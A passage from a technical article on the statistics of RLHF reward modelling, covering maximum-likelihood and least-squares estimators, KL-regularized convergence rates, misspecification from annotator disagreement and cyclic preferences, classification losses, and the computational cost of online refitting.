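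probability of any mistake ≤ e^(d − n/(C²κ²H)),

where C is the constant in the lemma and κ is the curvature constant for a reward range of 2L. The plain MLE therefore has the same dependence on n/H as RL-LOW.

The MLE can also be more accurate than RL-LOW in large samples. RL-LOW weights each pair by its number of labels, even though the estimated log-odds are much noisier for a lopsided pair than for an even one. Suppose the reward has one feature, with a weight of 1, and the feature difference is 1 in half the comparisons and 4 in the other half. The large-sample variance of RL-LOW's estimate is then about 50% higher than the MLE's.

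The exponential rate is consistent with the four-response problem in which greedy selection fails at every n. In that problem, the crucial pair receives one label however large n is, so its share of the comparisons is 1/n. H therefore grows in proportion to n, so n/H never becomes large. RL-LOW fails in the same way. After the unlucky label, it sets the gap between responses 2 and 3 to +2L, picks response 1 and loses about 1.

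Chen and Tan's simulation compares RL-LOW with pessimistic MLE, not with greedy selection from the plain MLE. It uses two prompts with ten responses each, five features, and equal numbers of comparisons for all 90 pairs. Over 200 runs, RL-LOW did worse on small datasets and better once n exceeded about 150. Chen and Tan present this as support for the theory, but the exponential phase probably begins at a much larger n. The second-best response trails the best by 0.05 and γ averages 5 over the compared pairs, which suggests an H of around 2,000. At n = 400, the size used in one of their plots, n/H would be only 0.2.

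### When each pair has one label

Most preference datasets for language models label each pair once. Every win share is then 0 or 1, and clipping turns it into log-odds of −2L or +2L. The size of these log-odds depends only on L, the assumed limit on rewards. Every preferred response appears better by 2 if L = 1, and by 10 if L = 5.

Least squares can average these extreme values over many pairs, but the average is not the true gap. If the true gap is g, the expected clipped log-odds are

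2L(2σ(g) − 1) = 2L × tanh(g/2).

For small gaps this is close to Lg, so the estimates are scaled by a common factor and the order of the responses stays the same. For large gaps the curve flattens, which can change the order.

Suppose a correct answer adds 4 to the reward and each worked example adds 1. Half the comparisons are between a correct and an incorrect response, and the other half are between responses that differ by one example. With L = 4, RL-LOW's estimates approach 7.7 for correctness and 3.7 for an example as n grows. RL-LOW therefore ranks an incorrect response with three examples (11.1) above a correct one with none (7.7), although their true rewards are 3 and 4, and more comparisons make this mistake more certain. The MLE, fitted to the same labels, converges to the true weights, so with enough comparisons it ranks the correct response higher.

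Chen and Tan's theorem doesn't cover the case where each pair has one label, because it fixes the list of pairs and lets the number of labels on each one grow. Their proof bounds the bias from each pair by a multiple of 1/√(labels on that pair), which doesn't shrink as n grows if every pair has only one label. Their second guarantee has the same problem. It bounds the expected loss of RL-LOW at order 1/√n for any n, slightly better than the √(log n/n) they derive for pessimistic MLE, but its constant grows like √n when each pair has one label, so the bound stops shrinking.

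In the simulation, each pair had one label for n up to 90 and two for larger n up to 180. RL-LOW did reasonably well because the gap between two responses to a prompt never exceeded 0.45. The tanh curve is almost straight over that range, so treating win shares as linear in the gap does little harm. Grouping comparisons with the same feature difference would also fix the method in this toy example, but features computed from text rarely coincide.

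One label per pair also undermines the private version of RL-LOW, which adds random noise to the win shares so that the output reveals little about any one person's label. The noise is inversely proportional to the number of labels on a pair, so it shrinks faster than the sampling error, and privacy does not worsen the exponent when every pair has many labels. With one label per pair and the simulation's privacy settings, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.1, while the win share can only be 0 or 1.

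### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Suboptimality can fall like 1/n even in the worst case if we measure it in the penalised objective of RLHF, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy (the reference policy). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to prove this. Earlier analyses used the same objective but obtained only a 1/√n rate.

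The rates differ because the penalty changes the shape of the objective. Without the penalty, the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy puts all the probability on one response. A small error in the rewards can then change which response it picks, with a loss proportional to the error. With the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), so small reward errors change these probabilities only slightly. The penalized objective is smooth and has zero slope at its maximum, so the loss from a small change in the probabilities is proportional to the square of that change.

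The loss from using the policy π̂ computed from fitted rewards instead of the best policy π* is exactly β × KL(π̂, π*). For small errors, this is approximately

(variance of the reward error under the policy) / (2β).

An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt doesn't change the variance, so the constants that comparisons can't determine don't add to the loss. Zhao and colleagues bound the loss, for errors of any size, by 1/β times the average squared reward error under an intermediate policy. For two responses with a true gap of 1, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the loss is 0.0037 if the gap is overestimated by 0.2 and 0.00095 if it is overestimated by 0.1. Since the squared reward error falls like d/n, the loss can fall like d/(βn).

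Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For small target losses ε, and β below 1/4, the number of comparisons must in the worst case be at least of order

log(covering number) × the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε².

The first term, 1/(βε), is smaller than 1/ε² only if the target loss ε is below β. With β = 0.1, the fast rate makes no difference at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.001 it reduces the term from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

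Their upper bound relies on collecting data in two stages. Labelers first compare responses drawn from the reference policy, and the team fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Labelers then compare responses drawn from the policy produced by this fit, and the team refits the reward on all the data. Up to factors of the logarithm of the covering number and e^R for the reward range, the first stage needs about D²/β² comparisons and the second about 1/(βε).

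D² measures coverage. Let h be the difference between any two reward functions in the class. After adjusting h by a constant on each prompt, h² at any single response must be at most D² times the average variance of h under the reference policy. Two reward functions therefore cannot agree on what the reference policy usually writes but disagree sharply elsewhere. For linear rewards, a well-designed reference policy can make D² proportional to d, but D² may be much larger when the reference policy is an ordinary language model.

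The first stage only has to reduce the reward error to about β on every response. The first policy then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of the final policy's, so the second-stage comparisons cover the responses the final policy is likely to produce. D² therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying the 1/ε term. Zhao and colleagues also give a bound under a different condition, which limits how much nearby policies can raise a response's probability, but in that bound the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε).

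### The fast rate with a fixed dataset

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team that can't collect a second round of labels can still reach the 1/n rate with plain maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset, without pessimism. The team fits the reward once and uses the policy that maximizes the fitted reward minus the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy can't raise or lower any response's reference probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so data that cover the reference policy also cover every policy the method could return.

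The cost of this argument is an exponential factor. The theorem requires

n ≥ (6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × (coverage coefficient) × log(M/δ)/ε

for M candidate reward functions, where the coefficient is about 1 if the compared responses come from the reference policy. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and a target loss of 0.01, this is about 220,000 comparisons for β = 1 and about 146 trillion for β = 0.1.

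Part of this factor reflects a real weakness of the method. Suppose β = 0.1, every response has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy generates one particular response once in 22,000 times. A dataset of a few thousand comparisons will probably not include that response, so the labels will not constrain its fitted reward. If its fitted reward is 1 and the others are fitted correctly, the new policy generates it half the time and loses 0.43 in the penalised objective. Greedy selection therefore needs at least on the order of e^(1/β) comparisons before its error can fall at the fast rate, unless the reward class rules out such errors.

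Pessimism protects against this kind of error. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work with reaching the same rate through pessimism when the data cover only the optimal policy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) is one of the papers that define such coverage, and it uses the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy.

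*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026) shows a similar trade-off in Q-learning, a method for problems with several steps. It proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/ε is enough with or without pessimism, but the bound without pessimism has an extra factor of e^(H(H + 1)/β), where H here is the number of steps. For a single step the factor is e^(2/β), as in the theorem for preferences. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't establish that greedy methods need the full factor.

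Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with β = 1, so they don't test small β. They used six responses and five-dimensional features, and collected labels during training. Greedy selection performed about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain responses, though its total loss was slightly higher.

The fast rate also depends on treating the penalised objective as the goal. In the example with two responses, a gap of 1 and β = 1, the optimal penalised policy picks the worse response 27% of the time, however much data is collected. To approach the response with the highest reward, the team has to lower β as n grows, which raises the estimation term d/(βn). The same trade-off appears in Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO, and the best choice of β gives the 1/√n rate again.

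### Labels without noise

The 1/√n error in the reward itself comes from label noise. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, study a problem without this noise. A learner sees pairs of samples from an unknown distribution and labels showing which sample in each pair is more probable under that distribution. The learner uses them to estimate the distribution's parameter, not to fit a reward model.

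For a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, the more probable of two samples is the one closer to θ. If the lower sample is labeled the winner, θ must lie below their midpoint, and if the higher one is, θ must lie above it. After n labels, θ therefore lies between the highest midpoint known to be below it and the lowest midpoint known to be above it.

This interval has an average length of about 3.5/n, because the midpoints have roughly constant density near θ and the closest one on each side bounds the interval. With 100 pairs, the centre of the interval has a typical error of 0.013, compared with 0.071 for the average of all 200 samples. With 10,000 pairs, the errors are 0.00013 and 0.0071. Jourdan and colleagues prove the 1/n rate for a wider class of distributions, along with a lower bound of the same order in n.

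Fitting the labels with the usual logistic loss does not achieve this rate. Jourdan and colleagues analyse an estimator that adds the log loss on the preferences to the log loss on the samples. Its asymptotic variance is smaller with noiseless labels than with noisy ones, but its error still falls like 1/√n because the loss averages over all the labels, while the faster estimator relies on the few that constrain θ most tightly. Noisy labels help even less in the normal example. Each label adds at most 0.5 units of information to the 2 units in the samples, which reduces the standard error by at most 11%.

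The idea of ruling out parameters carries over to reward models. If the better response always wins, each label shows on which side of the plane θ·z = 0 the parameter lies. With two features and feature differences pointing in random directions, the possible directions of θ span an angle of about 360/n degrees. The same argument works for any finite class of M reward functions that contains the truth. A candidate that misorders a share s of pairs agrees with n random labels with probability (1 − s)^n, which is at most e^(−sn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the labels therefore misorders at most

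log(M/δ)/n

of new pairs from the same source. With a million candidates, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.01, that is 0.18% of pairs.

The scale of θ can't be recovered as it can in the normal example, where the cut-off points have known positions on the number line and so locate θ. In a linear reward model, every plane passes through the origin, and multiplying θ by 10 changes no label. Noiseless comparisons can therefore reveal which response is best, but not whether a gap is 0.1 or 10, which matters for a policy with a KL penalty. The data are also always separable, so the unrestricted MLE has no finite value. Jourdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, even with noiseless answers, the parameters of a reward can remain unidentifiable without strong assumptions.

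When an estimator treats every label as a hard constraint, a single wrong label can exclude the true parameter or leave no parameter that fits. If 1% of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 labels contain no mistake is 37%. Human labelers disagree far more than 1% of the time, so this approach is unsuitable for their judgements. It is better suited to labels from an answer key or a fixed scoring program, where repeating a comparison always gives the same result.

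## What the estimator converges to when the preference model is wrong

The efficiency results and error bounds so far assume that some parameter value reproduces the true choice probabilities. If none does, the model is misspecified, and the MLE converges to a value that depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they prefer.

### The closest model on the sampled pairs

Suppose A beats B with probability p, and the fitted model gives A a chance of q. The expected log loss on this pair is

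entropy of the label + KL(p, q),

where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The entropy depends only on p, so fitting can reduce only the second term. With unlimited data, the MLE therefore minimises the average divergence over the compared pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for any process that produces comparisons.

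If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one reward function makes every divergence zero, and the weights don't matter as long as the data have enough coverage. When the model is wrong, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the weights determine how much each pair's fit counts. Two datasets from the same people can then give different rewards if they weight the pairs differently.

Suppose the true reward is 0 for a 100-word response, 1 for a 200-word response and 0.5 for a 300-word response, and the reward model's only feature is length. If people compare only 100-word and 200-word responses, the fitted weight is +1 per hundred words. If they compare only 200-word and 300-word responses, it is −0.5. If half the comparisons are of each kind, it is +0.22. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly in all three cases, so the error comes from modelling the reward as linear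 in length.

When every pair is close to evenly matched, the divergence is approximately (true log odds − fitted gap)²/8, so the estimator fits the log odds by least squares, weighted by how often each pair was sampled. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states this as a proposition and gives an example with three equally sampled pairs in which the fit ranks B above A, although people would judge A the best after deliberation.

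If the preference model is wrong, the estimator's limit depends on which pairs are compared, so two practices from earlier sections change it. One is choosing the most uncertain pairs, which would leave the limit unchanged if the model were right. The other is online RLHF, where the compared responses change with the policy.

In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal around the closest model on the sampled pairs, with the sandwich variance. The standard error therefore measures how far the estimate typically is from that model, but it doesn't measure how far the model's rewards are from people's true utilities.

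### When annotators disagree

Suppose 30% of people have a reward gap of +4 between responses A and B, and the other 70% have a gap of −1. The mean gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5, so A is better on average. If each label comes from a randomly chosen person, A wins with probability

0.3σ(4) + 0.7σ(−1) = 0.295 + 0.188 = 0.483.

The fitted gap approaches log(0.483/0.517), or about −0.07, which has the opposite sign from the mean gap. The minority already chooses A 98% of the time, so a stronger preference among them can barely raise A's overall share. Even if their gap were infinite, A's win probability would rise only to 0.488.

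The reversal becomes more likely with more data. The fitted reward is higher for B in about 63% of datasets with 100 labels, 86% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000.

Using the mean gap as the standard assumes that gaps are comparable between people, which may not be true. The Bradley–Terry scale measures how consistently a person chooses, so someone with a gap of 4 may read more carefully than someone with a gap of 1, rather than care four times as much.

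With only two responses, the model is correctly specified, because a gap of −0.07 reproduces the 48.3% exactly, so no check of the fit could reveal the disagreement. Misspecification appears with a third response. Suppose the minority rates C 4 below B and the majority rates C 1 above B. B then beats C 48.3% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A should beat C 46.6% of the time. A actually beats C 38.3% of the time, because an average of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model.

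### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed or a passing error of judgement. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons gives information about these grants a low score, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it.

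With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating a randomly chosen response. This holds if pairs are sampled uniformly and each response can have any reward. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For a response with reward r, the predicted rate is the average of σ(r − r′) over its opponents' rewards r′, where σ is the logistic function. This average rises with r, so a response that wins more often has a higher fitted reward.

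The Borda count can disagree with the majority on a pair. Suppose 55% of people rank A first and 45% rank it last, and in both groups 80% prefer B to C. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, but B's average win rate is 62.5% because it beats C 80% of the time. The fitted rewards are 0.14 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.49 for C, which give B a 55% chance of beating A when the true chance is 45%. Without C in the data, A would have a higher fitted reward than B.

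A can also have the highest mean utility in this example, if its supporters value it enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can differ from the order of mean utilities even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility in every pair.

The Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities, and averages the percentiles. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in a mean of the utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also rewards strategic answers, because someone who prefers B to A and A to C can help B by claiming to prefer C to A.

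The order matches mean utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Normal noise meets this condition, so using σ when people's choices follow the normal curve still gives the correct ranking in this setting. Errors in the ranking come from disagreement that is larger for some responses than for others.

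Replacing maximum likelihood would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utilities, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons. In their model, each person always chooses the response with the higher utility, so doubling a minority's utilities can reverse the order of the means without changing any label.

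Another natural remedy is a mixture model, which fits several groups of annotators, each with its own rewards. Fang and colleagues describe these models as practically appealing but notoriously hard to analyse. Pairwise labels may not contain enough information to identify the groups. If half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first ranks B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying the mix of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses.

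Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, still by maximum likelihood. A wide distribution signals hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, where half the labels are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without giving the model that information. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

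| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, both, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from scoring each response by the low end of its distribution. When responses were scored by their average instead, the new model did worse than the standard one on both measures. Scoring by the low end is a choice to avoid responses that people disagree about, and it would also penalise an answer that is valuable to a minority, such as the advice on Pell Grants.

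### Cyclic preferences

Groups can have cyclic preferences even when no individual does. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function reproduces this, because the three reward differences around the cycle would all have to be positive and sum to zero. Jourdan and colleagues cite this effect of averaging across people as a source of misspecification in their analysis.

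The fitted rewards then depend entirely on the sampling.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0 | −0.37 | 0.37 |

The fitted model can rank any of the three responses first, depending on which pair the team compares least. In the second row, the model gives A a 68% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 33%. If the team compares each pair equally often, the model predicts people's choices no better than chance, although they can be predicted correctly two times out of three.

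Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting parameters. The win probabilities for m items have m(m − 1)/2 free values, while the Bradley–Terry model has m − 1, so for ten items the model has 9 parameters to fit 45 probabilities. They list methods that estimate the whole table of probabilities under weaker assumptions, and others that rank items by simple win counts. Win counts are robust and require little computation, but they do not use indirect comparisons, such as comparing A with C through their results against B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes another approach, which drops the single score and treats alignment as a game between two policies.

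It is hard to say how common cycles are in preference data for language models, because a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and most datasets have only two.

### Which datasets fit the Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of the annotators. Each record contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. For any two responses A and B, the odds that A wins are the frequency of records in which A beats B, divided by the frequency of records in which B beats A. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when these odds equal h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h of the prompt and response. The reward is then log h.

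One way to guarantee this is to draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser from p₋. The odds are then p₊(A)p₋(B)/(p₊(B)p₋(A)), so the reward is

r = log(p₊/p₋).

Some teams build preference data by taking every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The fit is well specified, but the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the response. A response that makes up 20% of the strong model's responses and 5% of the weak model's gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. Any feature more common in the strong model's responses raises the reward, whether or not people like it.

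Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this independence as a diagnostic, since data that strongly violate it may be misspecified. They give the example of preferred responses made by editing the rejected ones. But ordinary preference data violate it too, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If people compare two independent samples from a policy, the frequency of a record with winner A and loser B is proportional to

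π(A)π(B) × e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where π is the policy's probability of a response. The sum in the denominator does not split into a factor for A and a factor for B, so the winner and loser are dependent. What the theorem guarantees is that some other dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. A test for independence would therefore reject plenty of data that the model fits perfectly.

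To check the theory, Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated comparisons of 16 items, first with Bradley–Terry preferences and then with cycles added. They built the cycles so that every item gained as many wins as it lost, which leaves the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged.

| Comparisons | Reward error, no cycles | Reward error, with cycles | Error in win probability, no cycles | Error in win probability, with cycles |
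|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The rewards approached the same target in both cases, and the predicted probabilities stayed further from the true ones when there were cycles. This confirms the theorem for a kind of misspecification that can't shift the rewards, whereas violations that change the items' win rates would.

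In the rest of their analysis, they return to data that follow the Bradley–Terry model and study what makes a reward easy to learn. They name two factors, the size of the true reward gaps and connectivity, which is related to coverage. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of reward functions in the class, of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test pairs. In simulations, spreading the rewards further apart without changing their order improved accuracy, mostly on small datasets. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

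Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. They read the results as evidence that connectivity explains differences that the reward gaps do not.

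The evidence is thin because PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. By definition, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the reported value for UltraFeedback's own training pairs is about 0.0009. Unless the training and test pairs differ greatly, this low value probably comes from sampling error in the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix.

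### Asking only for the right order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, which they call order consistency, and need not predict choice probabilities. If the system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same result. Order consistency is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the differences between rewards determines how far the policy moves.

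One alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss is ordinary classification. Each response becomes a separate training example, labelled 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and the classifier's log odds serve as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, because it processes each response separately.

The classifier estimates how often a response beats its usual opponents. With uniformly sampled pairs and a flexible enough model, this gives the Borda order, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Classification therefore doesn't resolve disagreement between annotators. In the example with groups of 30% and 70% of people, A wins 48.3% of the time and still gets the lower score. Sun and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single true reward exists and that the better response wins at least half the time.

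When the Bradley–Terry model is true, classification can misrank responses because it does not account for their opponents. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and mostly faces a response with a reward of 2, while B has a reward of 0 and mostly faces one with a reward of −1. A wins about 27% of its comparisons and B about 73%, so the classifier ranks B higher. The MLE accounts for the opponents and ranks A higher, provided that some comparisons link the two pairs.

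Differences between prompts cause a similar bias. When gaps are small and the classifier is linear, the fitted weight of a feature that is uncorrelated with the others is its true weight multiplied by the share of its variance that lies within prompts. If correctness and length have the same true weight, but correctness varies only within prompts and three quarters of the variance in length lies between prompts, the classifier gives length a quarter of the weight it gives correctness. A flexible classifier that takes the prompt as input can learn to correct for this, given enough data.

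In practice, the harm may be small. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments on stored features from six language models, with labels simulated from an existing reward model. They scored each method by the quality of its best pick from 500 responses. Bradley–Terry training did better than classification when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse above that. With label noise fixed at a moderate level, classification did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000.

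InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each erred independently at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%, which is in the range where classification did better.

The simulated annotators in these experiments chose the better response with probability σ(β × gap), exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the experiments do not test robustness to a wrong preference model. The results also do not contradict the theorem that the MLE is efficient, because a neural network trained on 40,000 noisy labels is far from meeting its conditions. The network trained with the classification loss may simply have overfitted less.

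Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward model, mainly when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. A reward model can label pairs from different prompts as easily as any others, but people may find it much harder to compare, for example, a good recipe with a good proof.

### Estimators that don't need the model

A team can also choose a target that makes sense whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, and then estimate it efficiently. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards, ranking a fixed list of language models rather than fitting reward models. Its targets are functions of the true win probabilities on each prompt, averaged over prompts. One is the Borda count. Another is the set of scores whose differences best fit the log odds by ordinary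 least squares, with equal weight on every pair. These are the Bradley–Terry scores if that model holds. If it doesn't, they are still well defined and, unlike the MLE's target, do not depend on how often each pair was compared.

The estimator starts with a machine-learning model that predicts the win probabilities, and then uses the human labels to correct its errors. For the win rate of one language model against another, the estimate is

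average prediction + average of (label − prediction)/(chance of being labelled),

where prompts without a label add nothing to the second average. Suppose an automated judge gives model A a 60% chance on each of 10,000 prompts, and people label a random 1,000 of them, of which A wins 520. The correction is −0.08, and the estimate is 52%. A judge this crude adds nothing to the human labels, but one whose predictions vary correctly from prompt to prompt would reduce the variance. For other targets, the correction also includes a factor for how strongly the target depends on each win probability.

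Frauen and colleagues prove that this estimator has the lowest possible large-sample variance when nothing is assumed about the form of the preferences. The proof requires that every pair has a positive chance of being labelled on every prompt, that the decision to label does not depend on the answer once the prompt is known, and that the squared error of the predictions shrinks faster than 1/√n.

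In simulations with 3,000 samples, corrected nominal 95% confidence intervals for the Bradley–Terry scores contained the true values in 90% of runs, compared with 5% for uncorrected intervals. With 2,000 samples, the corrected intervals contained the true values in only 85% of runs, so they can still be too narrow.

In another simulation, they moved the preferences gradually away from the Bradley–Terry model. When the model was true, the most accurate estimator was one that assumed it, but the least-squares version did better once the model was false. How much accuracy least squares loses when the model is true depends on the gaps between the rewards. Suppose three items have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and people compare each pair equally often. Without prompts to account for, the least-squares estimate of the largest gap has 1.9 times the variance of the MLE, because it weights the lopsided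 pair the same as the closer ones. If the items are evenly matched, the two variances are equal.

A reward model can't meet the conditions of this theory, because responses rarely recur as the models on a leaderboard do. Two particular responses to a prompt may have had one chance in a million of being compared, so their label would get a weight of a million, and most pairs would have no label. Developers can apply part of the idea by weighting the log loss so that the comparisons resemble a chosen mixture of pairs. In the cyclic example with shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, weighting the comparisons so that all three pairs count equally brings the rewards back to zero. However, it also reduces the effective sample size to about 62% of the original, which is an unnecessary loss if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

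## The computational cost of maximum likelihood and of its alternatives

Unlike the least-squares fit in RL-LOW, the MLE has no closed-form solution, so an iterative algorithm has to approximate it. This takes little computation for a single dataset, but it becomes a problem in online RLHF, where labels keep arriving and many theoretical algorithms refit the reward model after each one.

### The cost of an exact fit

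At the MLE, the gradient Σ(σ(θ·z) − y)z equals zero. We generally can't solve this equation for θ algebraically because θ is inside σ. Gradient descent instead starts from a guess and repeatedly steps against the gradient, and each step takes one pass over all n comparisons. If the comparisons cover every direction, each pass shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) passes.

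Making ε much smaller than 1/n has little benefit, because the finite number of labels already limits accuracy. With ε near 1/n, the fit takes about log n passes, or n log n gradient evaluations. For 100,000 comparisons, that is about 11.5 passes, or 1.2 million gradient evaluations.

This count leaves out a constant that can be large. The number of passes in plain gradient descent is proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. Multiplying each gradient by V⁻¹, where V is the average of zzᵀ, removes the part of this ratio that comes from the features. The remaining ratio is at most κ/4, which is 2.4 for a reward range of 2 and about 5,500 for a range of 10. Newton's method usually takes only a few passes, but each pass takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations instead of nd.

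If the team refits the model after every comparison, the refit at comparison t takes about t log t evaluations, and the total over n comparisons is of order n² log n. The total depends heavily on how often the team refits.

| Schedule for 100,000 comparisons | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| One fit at the end | 1.2 million |
| Refit from scratch after every comparison | 55 billion |
| One pass after every comparison, starting from the last estimate | 5 billion |
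| Refit from scratch after every 5,000 comparisons | 12 million |
| Refit from scratch each time the dataset doubles | 2.2 million |
| Use each comparison once | 100,000 |

Refitting after every comparison takes n² log n computation in total. Starting each fit from the last estimate removes the logarithm, since one new comparison barely moves the minimum. Refitting only when the dataset doubles takes less than twice the computation of a single fit. The current estimate always uses at least half of the labels, so in large samples its standard error is at most about 1.4 times that of a fresh fit. A team can therefore use maximum likelihood online without refitting after every comparison, if it accepts slightly outdated estimates.

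### Updating on each comparison once

*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (NeurIPS 2025) is the current version of the paper in which Li and colleagues prove the local error bound described earlier. Their estimator uses each comparison once and then discards it.

It can do this because the total loss on past comparisons is shaped roughly like a bowl near its minimum. A quadratic function describes a bowl using only its lowest point and its curvature, so an algorithm can store those two things in place of the data. Implicit online mirror descent, an earlier method from research on logistic bandits, chooses the new estimate that minimises

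ℓ(θ) + (θ − θₜ)ᵀH(θ − θₜ)/(2η).

Here ℓ is the log loss on the new comparison, θₜ is the current estimate and η is a step size. The matrix H is λI plus the sum of the curvatures σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ of all earlier comparisons, each evaluated at the estimate made just after that comparison. H penalizes changes to θ more in directions that past comparisons have already determined than in other directions.

This minimisation still needs about log t steps at comparison t, though each step involves only one comparison. Standard online mirror descent avoids the inner steps by replacing ℓ with its tangent at the current estimate, which gives a closed formula. But it uses the slope at the old estimate, whereas the implicit method in effect uses the slope at the new one, and Li and colleagues note that this weakens the convergence rate. They therefore approximate ℓ by its tangent plus a quadratic term. With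 g = (σ(θₜ·z) − y)z as the gradient, the update is as follows:

1. Add the new comparison's curvature, multiplied by η, to H. Call the result H̃.
2. Move the estimate to θₜ − ηH̃⁻¹g.
3. If this point lies outside the allowed set, take the closest point inside it, measuring distance with H̃.
4. Add the comparison's curvature at the new estimate to H.

Suppose only the gap between A and B is unknown, with λ = 1, η = 1 and a starting estimate of 0. After A wins once, the implicit method gives 0.401, the tangent method 0.5 and the quadratic version 0.4. If B then wins, the quadratic version gives −0.004. If B wins first and A second, it gives +0.004. A ridge-regularised MLE gives 0 in either order. The quadratic version's estimate therefore depends on the order of the data, though only slightly in this example.

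### Time and memory

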